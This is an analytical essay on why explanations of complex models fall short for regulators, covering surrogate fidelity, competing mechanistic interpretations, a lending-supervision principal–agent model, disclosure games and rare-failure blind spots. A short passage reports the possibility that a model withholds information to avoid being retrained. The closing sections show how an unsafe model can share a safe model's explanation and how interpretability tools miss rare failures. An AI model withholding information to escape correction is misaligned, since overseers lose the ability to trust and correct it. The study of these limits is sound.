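Rao constructs an explanation by cutting the range of each of the d variables into m equal slices. This divides the input space into m^d cubes, and the explanation records the model's output at the centre of each. No point in a cube is further than √d/(2m) from the centre, so if the model has Lipschitz constant L, the error is at most L√d/(2m). Using at least L√d/(2δ) slices per variable is enough to keep the error within δ. For a fixed number of variables, the length of the description is then of the order of (L/δ)^d log(L/δ).

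With L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, two variables require 225 cubes, five require about 6.4 million and ten require about 10¹⁵. These figures apply to one method of explanation, and a better method may need far less. For example, a linear formula in ten variables takes only eleven numbers.

Rao offers a lower bound to show that the exponential growth is unavoidable. Rao claims that for any L-Lipschitz function of d variables, every explanation of at most k bits has a worst-case error of at least the order of L × 2^(−k/d). This can't be right, because a constant function is L-Lipschitz for every L and a program of a few bits explains it perfectly. The proof treats L as a minimum on how much the function varies, when it is only a maximum. It also assumes that an explanation gives the same output throughout each region of the input space, which isn't true of a linear formula. Even if the bound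 were true, it would only require k to grow in proportion to the number of variables, not exponentially.

A different argument shows that some smooth functions really are that hard to explain. A space of ten variables can be divided into 10¹⁰ cubes with sides of 0.1. Each cube can contain either a bump of height 0.05 or a dip of the same depth, with slopes of 1. Any two such functions differ by 0.1 at the centre of some cube, so no single explanation can have an error below 0.05 for both. There are 2^(10¹⁰) of these functions, each needing its own explanation, so at least one needs about ten billion bits. A smooth model therefore may or may not have a short explanation.

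Rao argues that local explanations avoid this problem because their length grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ for a neighbourhood of radius r. That is true when r is no more than δ/L, since one number then describes the whole neighbourhood. In the example above, this covers only inputs within 0.05 of the case being explained. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof uses a program that finds which small region an input falls in and returns the value for that region. There are about (Lr/δ)^d such values, and the proof doesn't count the bits needed to store them. When those bits are counted, the length of the explanation again grows exponentially with d.

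### Why real models may be easier to describe

Real inputs occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Someone with a large mortgage usually has a long credit history, for instance, and most combinations of 518 credit variables match no real person. If the inputs lie on or near a surface of lower dimension, an explanation needs to cover only that surface to have a low expected error. Rao proves that, for smooth functions, the exponent in the length of the explanation in this case falls from the number of variables to the dimension of the surface, for example from 1,000 to 10.

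This reduction is very large but may not be enough. With a tolerance of 0.05, the leading term is still (1/0.05)¹⁰, or about ten trillion. An explanation of a page or two requires additional structure, such as a few variables that account for most of the variation in the model's output. The guarantee also covers only inputs on the surface, so it may no longer hold if a recession changes who applies.

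Training is a second source of structure. Anyone who has the training program, the data and the random seed can reproduce a model by rerunning the program, so the model's complexity is no greater than the combined length of all three. The number of parameters sets another upper limit, and a model may be simpler than either limit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that only a fraction of a network's connections are critical to its performance. A model with a billion parameters may therefore compute something much simpler than a billion arbitrary numbers.

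Nobody can calculate how much simpler an explanation is than the model it describes, but an analyst can measure how well a given type of explanation fits. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) proposes a "linearity score" for networks that predict quantities. The score is the share of the variation in a network's predictions that a linear surrogate, a linear model fitted to those predictions, reproduces. On both synthetic and real data, some surrogates scored highly but lacked the network's accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases they predicted the real outcomes less well than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

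Suppose, for example, that a linear model accounts for 70% of the variation in house prices and a network for 75%. A surrogate could reproduce 95% of the variation in the network's predictions and still account for only 69% of the variation in prices. The missing 5% would then include the network's whole advantage in accuracy over the linear model, which was the lender's reason for using it, and quite possibly the behaviour that a supervisor most wanted to understand.

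### A limit that comes from the task

Rao's regulatory theorem assumes that unrestricted capability brings complexity. Suzuki and Wang derive a limit from the difficulty of the task instead. They call an explanation completely faithful if a program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. Leaving out some small terms, and measuring everything in bits, they prove that

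average surprise + average length of explanation ≥ average complexity of the right answer

Surprise is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so a good model has low surprise. The complexity of the answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question. A completely faithful explanation can serve as a codebook. Someone who has it can specify the right answer in about as many additional bits as the model's surprise, so the explanation's length plus the surprise must be at least about the answer's complexity. If answers have an average complexity of 1,000 bits and the model's average surprise is 200 bits, the explanation needs at least about 800 bits.

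The limit is fairly weak for a chatbot. An answer's complexity is never much greater than its length, because a program can simply print it, so the inequality doesn't require an explanation much longer than a typical answer. A few pages would satisfy it. Applying the inequality to a large batch of questions would give a stronger limit for an explanation of the whole model. But if the answers' complexity comes mostly from random variation in wording, the model's surprisal will account for it and the explanation can still be short.

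Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. Their theorem supports this when the task is sufficiently complex and the explanation must be completely faithful to the model. They leave open how much an explanation must lose if it only has to be right about 99% of outputs, which is the more useful question for a regulator. The answer depends on which 1% the explanation gets wrong, and therefore on which part of the model the regulator or the firm chooses to describe.

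### Several explanations for the same evidence

An explanation can match every observation perfectly and still be wrong about why the observations came out as they did. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, put this in a short equation. Let O be everything that someone has observed and Z a hidden attribute or mechanism. Let p(o) be the distribution of the observations and q(z | o) a proposed account of how the hidden factor relates to them. Together they give

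p_q(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o), with ∫ p_q(o, z) dz = p(o)

According to the second part, summing over all values of the hidden factor gives back the original observations, whichever account q one starts with. The observations therefore give no reason to prefer one account over another.

Suppose that 100 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers with past arrears default again. One explanation is that 80 of them lost their jobs and 20 were careless with money. Another is that 20 lost their jobs and 80 were careless. If the lender's files do not record the reasons, both explanations fit the files exactly, though the first might justify a payment holiday and the second a refusal. Ten times as many files of the same kind would not show which is right. Mukundan and colleagues point out that disclosing how the model computes its score would not help either, because the uncertainty is about the borrowers. The lender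 would need a new kind of evidence, such as employment records, or a defensible assumption to choose between the explanations.

The same reasoning applies to the model itself if O is a record of its inputs and outputs and Z is its internal mechanism. Researchers can also look inside the model, where they can observe the mechanism and interfere with it. Méloux and colleagues tested whether this is enough to identify the mechanism, using networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They looked for subnetworks that reproduced the behaviour on their own, and for places where the network's internal states matched the steps of a proposed algorithm.

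Researchers found many subnetworks of a neural network that computed XOR without error, and several valid interpretations of any given one. Two different algorithms both matched the network perfectly, even when the researchers altered its internal states to see whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Each algorithm also matched the network in more than one place.

Researchers disagree about whether a network has one true explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that it does, and judges other explanations by how closely they match that one. In reply to this general position, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that even someone who believes in a single true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates. Such evidence may be missing because there are too few tests to separate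 the candidates, or because the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. More targeted interventions can help in the second case. Choosing the simplest candidate does not always work, since several incompatible ones can be equally simple.

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent responses. The paper recommends checking explanations of AI in a similar way, by applying the same explanation method to copies of the network with random weights. If the method finds an equally convincing mechanism in those copies, its finding about the real network is weak evidence. Twenty random copies are enough for a basic test. If the method has found only noise, the real network will outscore all twenty about one time in 21. A regulator could ask for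 this result without being able to judge the explanation itself.

A regulator may not care which of several explanations is true if they all predict the same behaviour, but the choice matters when their predictions differ on new inputs. Mukundan and colleagues cite research on models that detected pneumonia in X-rays. The models' performance varied between hospitals, and they could exploit information specific to a hospital. Suppose that one hospital treats many more pneumonia patients than another and that its X-rays carry a distinctive mark. "The model examines the lungs" and "the model recognises the hospital" might then predict almost the same outputs on the original data but different outputs at a third hospital, where only one explanation could be right.

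### Surrogates on unfamiliar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early controlled test of how simplified models behave on new inputs. The researchers trained small language models on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict which closing bracket came next when its opening bracket was at least ten positions back. They were perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones, and right about 75% of the time on sequences nested more deeply than any in training.

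The researchers then simplified the part of each model that determines which earlier bracket it uses. One version kept only the few dimensions that captured most of the variation in the model's internal representations, a common first step in interpreting a network. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from those of the original, which still did well. A version with eight dimensions failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12, which the original often handled correctly. An analyst relying on either version would have underestimated what the original model could do.

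Another simplification restricted the model to the single bracket it scored as most relevant. This version matched the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate at greater depths, so it would have overstated the model's reliability. A surrogate can therefore pass one test on unfamiliar data and fail another, and it is hard to predict whether it will overstate or understate the model's accuracy.

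Friedman and colleagues repeated the exercise with somewhat larger models that predicted the next character in computer code. They trained the models on functions written in Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified models matched the originals less often in the new languages, but showed no clear loss of fidelity on more deeply nested Java code. The worst case involved a component that helps the model repeat a word from earlier in the code. When the researchers simplified it, predictions of repeated words agreed with the original's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in another language. These models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. Simplifying a whole model could well widen the gaps.

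Outside researchers often cannot inspect a commercial model, so they study an open one and hope that the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by comparing eleven models from four families, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen. Their main test used 3,270 yes/no questions, each with a passage of text. They recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes", then deleted one sentence of the passage at a time to see how much the answer depended on it.

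Agreement between two models was measured by r², the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line fit to the other's can account for. For the typical pair, r² was 0.72 for the models' answers, 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words. Two models can thus give similar answers while relying on different parts of the text.

Part of the high agreement on answers arose because both models often knew the right one. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", agreement was 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for sentence effects, and among those whose correct answer was "no", the difference disappeared. The results therefore show mainly that overall agreement on answers is a poor guide to how similar the models are in either their answers or their reasons, and less that models agree on answers but disagree on reasons. The models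 are also fairly old. Chlenski and colleagues could not include the GPT-5 or Claude families because their developers do not reveal the probabilities the method needs.

A closer test of one pair of models used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time. Chance would have given 29%, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave 63%. On the other two thirds, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Its confidence in its own answers did not help identify the questions on which its predictions about GPT-4o were reliable.

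## Choosing what to explain when firm and regulator want different things

A short explanation leaves out most of a complex model, so someone has to decide what to include. This choice matters mainly when the firm and the regulator want different things, because otherwise the regulator could leave whatever the explanation omits to the firm. For example, a lender may want the most accurate credit score it can build, while its supervisor also wants majority and minority borrowers to get similar scores. Blattner and colleagues work out what the supervisor should ask to see in such a case, and when it would do better to ban complex models.

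Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The regulator (the principal) depends on the firm (the agent), which has abilities the regulator lacks and somewhat different aims. In this version, the regulator cannot pay the firm to behave well and can only decide which explanations to accept.

### What the regulator controls

The firm builds a model f that gives a score f(x) to an applicant with characteristics x. The outcome y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. The firm wants the smallest average squared error, 𝔼[(y − f(x))²]. The explanation is a linear surrogate that uses a short list T of variables. Its coefficients are the values of β that minimise

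𝔼[(f(x) − β·x_T)²]

Here x_T is the applicant's values on the variables in T, plus a constant, and β·x_T is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its coefficient. The regulator sees nothing of the model except these coefficients, but it knows how applicants' characteristics relate to repayment.

Let f_F be the model the firm would choose if there were no rules, and let a be the coefficients of its explanation. The remainder r(x) = f_F(x) − a·x_T is the part of the score that the linear formula misses. According to Proposition 1, if the regulator demands the coefficients b, the firm's best response is

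f̂(x) = b·x_T + r(x)

The regulator therefore dictates the linear part of the score, and the firm keeps its own remainder. Because the remainder is uncorrelated with every variable in T, the squared error splits into one sum for the linear part and another for the remainder. A change in the linear part then gives the firm no reason to change the remainder. Knowing this, the regulator picks the b that gives it the best result when combined with r(x).

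### Degrees and career gaps

The paper's main example has two independent yes/no variables. The first, x₁, equals 1 for half of all cases, and x₂ equals 1 for a share q of them, set at 0.3 in the illustration. Every possible score then has the form

f(x) = θ₀ + (x₁ − ½)θ₁ + (x₂ − q)θ₂ + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − q)θ₁₂

The average score is θ₀, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the average effects of x₁ and x₂. θ₁₂ measures how much the effect of one variable depends on the other. An explanation based on x₁ reveals θ₀ and θ₁, while one based on x₂ reveals θ₀ and θ₂.

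A general-purpose explanation uses whichever variable accounts for more of the variation in scores. The variance of x₁ is 0.25, and that of x₂ is q(1 − q), or 0.21. If the two effects are equally large, the explanation therefore uses x₁, even if the firm and the regulator agree completely about x₁ and disagree only about x₂. The gap between the variances grows as q gets smaller.

Suppose x₁ is a college degree and x₂ is a career gap. With new invented numbers, the hiring manager wants to add 0.30 to an applicant's score for a degree and subtract 0.30 for a gap. The company agrees about degrees but wants to subtract only 0.10 for a gap, because women have gaps more often. Each side's loss is the average squared difference between the actual scores and the scores it wants.

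| Rule set by the company | Deduction for a gap | Company's loss | Manager's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, explained by degree | 0.30 | 0.0084 | 0 |
| Scores based on degree alone | 0 | 0.0021 | 0.0189 |
| Any model, explained by gaps | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0084 |

If the average score is 0.50, the general-purpose explanation shows the company averages of 0.65 with a degree and 0.35 without. The company wants those averages, so it approves the model, and the manager keeps subtracting 0.30 for a gap. A targeted explanation would show averages of 0.59 without a gap and 0.29 with one. The company would demand 0.53 and 0.43 and get exactly the scores it wants, without learning how the manager treats degrees. Both sides would prefer this to scores based on degree alone.

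The company still does better with scoring on degrees alone than with the general-purpose explanation, because it wants to deduct only 0.10 for gaps. Ignoring gaps leaves the score 0.10 from the company's ideal, while letting the manager decide leaves it 0.20 away. If the company wanted to deduct 0.25, the general-purpose explanation would be better.

*Explanations with a Purpose* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2023) describes how the same thing can happen in lending, where x₁ is a past default and x₂ is a credit line secured on the borrower's home. The credit line is a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a downturn. An explanation based on past defaults lets a cautious supervisor lower scores across the board, but the lender still treats the credit line according to its average effect. Banning the credit line as a variable would stop that, but the score would lose information that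 both sides want it to use.

### When to allow complex models, and what to ask about them

The two theorems generalise the example. Let f_R be the regulator's ideal score. Theorem 1 concerns a choice between two policies. The regulator can restrict the firm to linear formulas in a short list S of variables, in which case it controls the whole model. Or it can allow any model and set the coefficients of a linear explanation that uses the list T. Allowing any model gives the regulator a better result if and only if

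min_β 𝔼[(f_F(x) − f_R(x) − β·x_T)²] < min_β 𝔼[(f_R(x) − β·x_S)²]

Complex models are better for the regulator when the part of the disagreement that the explanation cannot capture is smaller than the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple model cannot capture. If a lender and a supervisor disagree about only two variables, their disagreement is easy to describe, however complicated the ideal score is. Restricting firms to simple models makes sense if the regulator's ideal score is nearly linear, or if the disagreement is large and complicated.

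The condition applies when the firm and the regulator want different scores for the same applicants. If they disagree only about which applicants matter most, the theorem implies no conflict for a fully flexible model.

By Theorem 2, the regulator should choose the list of variables T, among those of the permitted length, that makes the left side of the inequality smallest. A general-purpose explanation uses the list that best fits f_F instead of f_F − f_R. It describes the firm's model well, but much of what it describes may not be in dispute.

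Suppose the regulator's only special concern is the difference in average score between majority and minority applicants, which it penalises at a rate λ. Its ideal score is then

f_R(x) = f_F(x) − c(m(x) − m̄), with c = λ / (2m̄(1 − m̄))

where m(x) is the chance that an applicant with characteristics x belongs to the majority and m̄ is the majority's share of all applicants. The disagreement is a multiple of m(x) − m̄, so the best explanation uses the variables that best predict group membership, not repayment. A regulator with suitable data can find them without knowing anything about the firm's model. If the explanation can use group membership itself, the regulator needs only the average score of each group. (The printed condition for this case multiplies the error in predicting membership by c, where squaring the disagreement gives c². The slip makes little difference in the credit study,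 whose results imply a c of about 1.)

### The credit study

To test the theory, Blattner and colleagues used the 300,000 credit files and 518 variables described earlier. Each explanation contained five variables. There are about 300 billion ways to choose five variables from 518, so they made the selection with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and the lender's model never used it. The simulated lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%. The results below are from the paper's latest version (May 2024) and cover the 20% of files that the researchers kept out of training.

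| Model in use | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice, no rule | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 |
| Lender's simple model | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 |
| Supervisor's simple model | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 |
| Any model, general-purpose explanation | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 |
| Any model, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 |

The general-purpose explanation consisted mostly of signs of past trouble, such as the share of a borrower's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted explanation shared two of its five variables but also included the borrower's average credit card limit and whether they usually paid off the balance. These reflect access to credit and differ more between the groups.

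The fall in the approval gap to 0.04 points is partly luck. It holds for one cut-off, and the gap in average score, which is what the supervisor penalises, is still about 4 points. The supervisor's ideal model would have approved minority applicants 2.3 points more often than majority applicants, rather than at equal rates. The paper's introduction also understates the effect of simple models. It gives the reduction in the approval gap as only 1.0 point, but in the paper's table the supervisor's simple model reduces the gap from 4.55 points to 1.0.

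In the downturn case, the researchers added 50,000 people whose credit card applications had failed. They assumed that all of them would default in a bad economy and repay in a good one. The supervisor cares only about the error in the bad economy. The lender weights that error at 20% and the good-economy error at 80%, which produces the last column.

| Model in use | Bad-economy error | Good-economy error | Lender's weighted error |
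|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's choice, no rule | 0.1778 | 0.0932 | 0.110 |
| Lender's simple model | 0.1959 | 0.1044 | 0.123 |
| Supervisor's simple model | 0.1752 | 0.1333 | 0.142 |
| Any model, general-purpose explanation | 0.1564 | 0.1231 | 0.130 |
| Any model, targeted explanation | 0.1555 | 0.1246 | 0.131 |

Targeting the explanation adds little here. A supervisor with full control of a complex model could achieve 0.1513 at best. The general-purpose explanation closes 81% of the gap between the unregulated result and that figure, and the targeted one closes 84%. Both explanations mostly describe past credit problems, which predict default in good times and bad. The effect on lending is also modest. In the bad economy, the targeted explanation reduces the share of eventual defaulters who are approved from 64.8% without regulation to 63.5%.

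### Whether both sides gain

Blattner and colleagues call complex models with an explanation a Pareto improvement over simple models, meaning that they make someone better off and nobody worse off. Such models cannot be a Pareto improvement over no regulation, because every constraint raises the lender's error.

The claim holds in the disparity case. With the targeted explanation, the lender's error is 0.1031, lower than with either simple model. The supervisor is also better off than with the lender's simple model, which has a larger error and a larger gap in scores. The supervisor's own simple model has a slightly smaller gap, but the supervisor would prefer it only if λ, the weight it puts on the gap, exceeded about 2.2. It prefers the targeted explanation to the general-purpose one if λ is above about 0.1. The reported results imply a λ of about 0.3, so it prefers the targeted explanation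 to both.

In the downturn case, whether both sides gain from the targeted explanation depends on which simple model the lender would otherwise have to use. The lender's weighted error is 0.131 under the targeted explanation, compared with 0.142 under the supervisor's simple model and 0.123 under its own. Both sides therefore gain relative to the supervisor's model, but the lender loses relative to its own. Theorem 1 supports the first comparison because it assumes that a regulator who insists on a simple model also sets its coefficients. A real rule would more likely limit the type of model and let the lender fit it to the data. Such a rule would be bad for the supervisor too, because the bad-economy error would rise from 0.1778 with no rule to 0.1959.

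A compromise could still make both sides better off than any simple model in the study. Suppose the supervisor demanded coefficients halfway between the lender's and its own. Proposition 1 implies that each applicant's score would then be the average of the score with no rule and the score under the full targeted constraint. The squared error of an average of two predictions is never larger than the average of their squared errors, so the lender's weighted error would be at most 0.121 and the bad-economy error at most 0.167. Both are below the best simple-model figures of 0.123 and 0.1752. But a supervisor that moves first and cares only about the bad economy has no reason to offer these terms.

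### The case for simple models

The best-known argument for the opposite policy comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models people can understand directly, not black boxes with explanations added afterwards. An added explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin also denied that interpretable models are usually much less accurate. With structured data and meaningful variables, such as criminal or credit records, a carefully built interpretable model often performs about as well as a complex one.

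In terms of Theorem 1, Rudin disputes the premise that a simple model must miss much of the regulator's ideal score. Blattner and colleagues instead dispute the premise that the regulator has to understand the whole model to control the part it cares about.

The credit study is not a strong test of Rudin's position. Its simple model is a linear formula in five variables with an error of 0.1103, which is worse than the 0.1031 of a commercial credit score alone. A linear formula in all 518 variables has an error of 0.0959, which closes 85% of the gap between the five-variable formula and the boosted trees. Most of the boosted trees' advantage therefore came from using more information rather than from their more complicated form. Nobody could take in a formula with 518 coefficients, but many readable models use more than 5 variables and far fewer than 518, including scorecards that award points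 for values within certain ranges. Blattner and colleagues report similar results with ten and twenty variables, though again only for linear formulas.

Simple models may also perform better when conditions change. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) trained several models on loans that the online lender LendingClub issued in 2011 and 2012, then tested them on loans from 2015 and 2016. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random borrower who defaulted than to one who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5. The AUROC of a transformer, a type of neural network, fell by 0.039 from 0.720. That of a boosted-tree model, like the one in the credit study, fell by 0.020, while that of a regression with eight variables picked by experts rose by 0.020.

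A model whose performance falls less can still be the worse model. Lukas also compared models that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients. A neural network's AUROC fell from 0.954 in the training period to 0.760 in the last test period, while a simple regression's went from 0.733 to 0.739. The network still did better in both test periods, and even its lowest score, 0.740, was above the regression's highest. If the 0.954 describes patients whose records the network had trained on, as the label "training AUROC" suggests, part of its fall reflects memorised cases rather than changes in medicine.

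Lukas nonetheless counts the regression as the winner, because the study's criterion in unstable fields is how little a model deteriorates. In a survey of 15 fields that Lukas describes as exploratory, an index of instability identified the better type of model by the same criterion in 13. A regulator has some reason to value stability, since it is hard to set conditions for a model whose accuracy might collapse. But testing on later data would have given the regulator a realistic estimate of the network's accuracy, and the more accurate model would then usually be the better choice.

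The study's practical advice is more persuasive than its scoring. It advises a firm to train a simple and a complex model on the same data, test both under changed conditions, and adopt the complex one only if it outperforms the simple one by a margin set in advance. The intensive-care network would pass if the margin were set at about 0.02 or less. This test is relevant to Theorem 1's assumption that the relationships in the training data still hold when the firm uses the model.

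### What the theory assumes

The division of control in Proposition 1 depends on squared error. A real lender's profit depends on its decisions, and squared error ignores the cut-off the lender uses to make them. If it approves everyone who scores above 85%, a change in score from 95% to 90% doesn't affect its profit, but a change from 86% to 84% loses it a customer. The firm's best response may therefore no longer be to leave the remainder alone, and the regulator may control less than the theory implies. Blattner and colleagues expect similar results for yes/no decisions but prove theirs only for scores.

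The best explanation also depends on how the regulator penalises differences between groups. The penalty in the study is proportional to the difference in average scores, so it rewards the lender for favouring minority applicants even after the difference has reached zero. A regulator that wanted equality would penalise the square of the difference. The best explanation might then need variables that predict both group membership and repayment.

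A more serious assumption is that the regulator knows what the conflict is. The theory still works if the regulator assigns probabilities to several possible conflicts and chooses the variables that do best on average, but the real conflict must be among them. A regulator that asks only about variables related to race may not learn that a lender underestimates risk in a downturn, and a regulator with several concerns may need more variables than it can follow. A fully readable model could reveal a problem that nobody had thought to look for. This is probably the best argument for simple models, but the theory can't be used to assess it because it assumes the regulator already knows exactly which score it wants.

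The theory also assumes that the regulator receives a correctly computed explanation. In practice, firms can influence the explanations they produce after the fact, so the regulator should compute the summary itself or appoint someone independent to do it. A linear summary requires only the model's outputs for applicants the regulator selects, so the firm would not need to hand over its code. But the regulator would need a legal right to run the model, as the EU's AI Office has for general-purpose models.

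Finally, the regulator in the theory acts only before deployment. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) compares rules that apply at three stages: a requirement to use simple models applies before training, an explanation requirement applies between training and deployment, and penalties for bad outcomes apply afterwards. Penalties can punish a lender for bad outcomes caused by a recession. But outcomes often take less work to check than a complex model, which matters to a regulator with few staff. A regulator could also combine the stages by requiring every lender to keep its model within certain limits and examining a particular model only after its results looked suspicious.

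### What firms disclose voluntarily

Regulators would not need to choose an explanation if firms volunteered everything relevant. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed that under some conditions they will. Suppose five lenders have approval gaps of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Each lender knows its gap and can prove it to the regulator or stay silent, but cannot lie.

If all five lenders stayed silent, the regulator would assume a gap of 2 points for each. The lenders with gaps of 0 and 1 therefore disclose, because doing so makes them look better. The average among the other three is 3, so the lender with a gap of 2 has a reason to disclose too. The lender with a gap of 3 then discloses to avoid being confused with the worst. Only the lender with a gap of 4 is still silent, so the regulator knows its gap without a report.

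For this to work, the regulator must be able to verify what firms disclose and must assume the worst of those that stay silent. Every firm must want its gap to look as small as possible, and disclosure must cost nothing. The regulator must also know that the firms have the information. If each lender has only an even chance of having measured its gap, and cannot prove that it hasn't, lenders with gaps of 3 or 4 points can pass for lenders that never checked. With equal numbers of lenders at each level, the regulator would estimate a silent lender's gap at about 2.4 points. That is smaller than these lenders' true gaps, so they stay silent.

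This condition often fails for AI models. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) gives the example of Amazon, which built a model for screening CVs and learned from its own tests that the model disadvantaged women. An outsider who did not know about the tests could not have concluded anything from Amazon's silence. A firm may also run twenty tests and publish only the five most flattering results, all of them accurate. Legally requiring firms to run a specified test would help in both cases, because the regulator would then know that a result exists.

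A lender with a good model may also stay silent because disclosure would help its competitors, so a regulator cannot assume that a silent lender has something to hide. Confidential disclosure to the regulator reduces this risk. But even a firm that hides nothing cannot make a complex model intelligible by handing over all of it. Milgrom's result concerns facts that the regulator can understand once it has them, such as an approval gap, so someone still has to decide which facts to extract from the model.

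An AI model could also decide what to reveal. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists Milgrom's work among the tools for studying what increasingly strategic models would disclose. It notes that, unlike in the usual economic setting, developers can retrain a model in response to what it does. A model that knows this might withhold information to avoid being changed. A firm that wanted to be open could then pass on an incomplete account without realising it.

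### Secrecy as a sign of conflict

Firms usually say they keep a model secret because competitors might copy it or applicants might game it, for example by changing something that raises their score without making them more likely to repay. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both can be good reasons. But secrecy also protects a firm that has designed its model for its own benefit at the public's expense, and such a firm would give the same reasons. They conclude that firms should not decide for themselves what to disclose, and that disclosure can be worthwhile even when it has drawbacks.

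They propose starting with a model's error profile, which shows how often it makes each type of mistake and for which groups. Publishing these rates would rarely reveal a trade secret or help anyone game the model. Large differences between groups, or a strong imbalance between types of error, would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure. Suppose a lender's model rejects 30% of the people who would have repaid and accepts only 2% of those who would default. The lender might justify this imbalance by showing that a default costs it far more than a lost customer. If it could not, the regulator could demand more information about the model's design, in confidence if necessary.

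An error profile could give a supervisor a first indication of where its interests conflict with the firm's, which the theory of targeted explanations assumes it already has. A supervisor that found many more wrongful rejections among minority applicants would know to ask for an explanation based on variables that predict minority status. Wrongful rejections are hard to count, though, because a lender seldom learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The method also needs enough mistakes to form a pattern, and an AI assistant that fails very rarely may not make any during testing.

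## Why an accurate explanation can miss a rare failure

Error profiles and targeted explanations rely on averages, so they are good at finding problems that affect many people. But a failure on one request in ten million hardly changes any average. An explanation can therefore match a model almost perfectly and still leave out the behaviour that ought to determine whether a regulator approves the model.

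### Safe and unsafe models with the same explanation

The argument has three premises:

- Many models share an explanation, as the hiring manager's two scoring rules did.
- An explanation places no limit on the behaviour it leaves out.
- The worst harm comes from inputs so rare that explanations leave them out.

If all three hold, a safe model and an unsafe one can have the same explanation, and a regulator that relies only on that explanation must approve both or reject both.

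For a linear surrogate that uses a list of variables T, it is possible to write down the unsafe model. Start with a safe model f. Let h(x) be 1 on the dangerous inputs and 0 on all others, and let γ·x_T be the linear formula in the surrogate's variables that fits h best. Then the model

f(x) + h(x) − γ·x_T

has exactly the same surrogate as f, because subtracting γ·x_T cancels the effect of h on the coefficients. If the dangerous inputs have a probability of one in ten million, γ·x_T is normally tiny too. The new model behaves almost exactly like f on ordinary inputs, but its output on the dangerous ones is higher by nearly 1.

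The construction fails if one of the surrogate's variables marks the dangerous inputs, because the linear formula can then reproduce h completely, and subtracting it removes the failure. So an explanation can reveal a rare failure only if whoever chose its variables included one that identifies those inputs.

A regulator may also know from other sources how common the failure is. If one in twenty comparable assistants had such a flaw, the regulator can start with a one in twenty estimate that this assistant has it too. If safe and flawed assistants are equally likely to have the explanation the regulator was given, it does not change that estimate.

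Methods that examine a model's internal activity can also miss rare failures. Researchers often describe this activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct it from a few features at a time. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that the autoencoder's training data are unlikely to contain any catastrophic inputs, so it may never learn the features that matter for them. Even a method that took such inputs into account could neglect them if researchers scored it on average performance. For example, a "lethality" feature might help estimate the chance of a catastrophe but be almost useless for modelling typical inputs.

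### A rare variable

The two-variable example from Blattner and colleagues shows how quickly a rare characteristic drops out of an explanation. Suppose a hospital's model scores how urgently patients need a test. It adds 1 point for high blood pressure, which half of the patients have, and 1 point for a heart condition, which a share q of them have regardless of blood pressure. An explanation that covers only blood pressure then captures

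0.25 / (0.25 + q(1 − q))

of the variation in scores. For a patient with the heart condition, its prediction is too low by 1 − q.

| Patients with the heart condition | Variation captured | Average squared error | Error for an affected patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 96.2% | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.01% | 99.96% | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| One in ten million | 99.99996% | 0.0000001 | 0.9999999 |

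As the condition becomes rarer, the explanation becomes more accurate overall but less accurate for the patients who have it. A hospital that required explanations to capture 95% of the variation would reject this one if 30% of patients had the condition but accept it if 1% did.

Suppose a faulty version of the model subtracts a point for the heart condition instead of adding one. This lowers the score of each patient with the condition by 2 points. If 0.01% of patients have the condition, the average scores with and without high blood pressure each fall by 0.0002, a difference that rounding to two decimal places would hide.

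### From average error to worst-case error

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Suppose a model and its explanation differ by at least t on a group of inputs with a combined probability of p. Those inputs alone contribute at least pt² to the expected squared error, ε, so

t ≤ √(ε/p)

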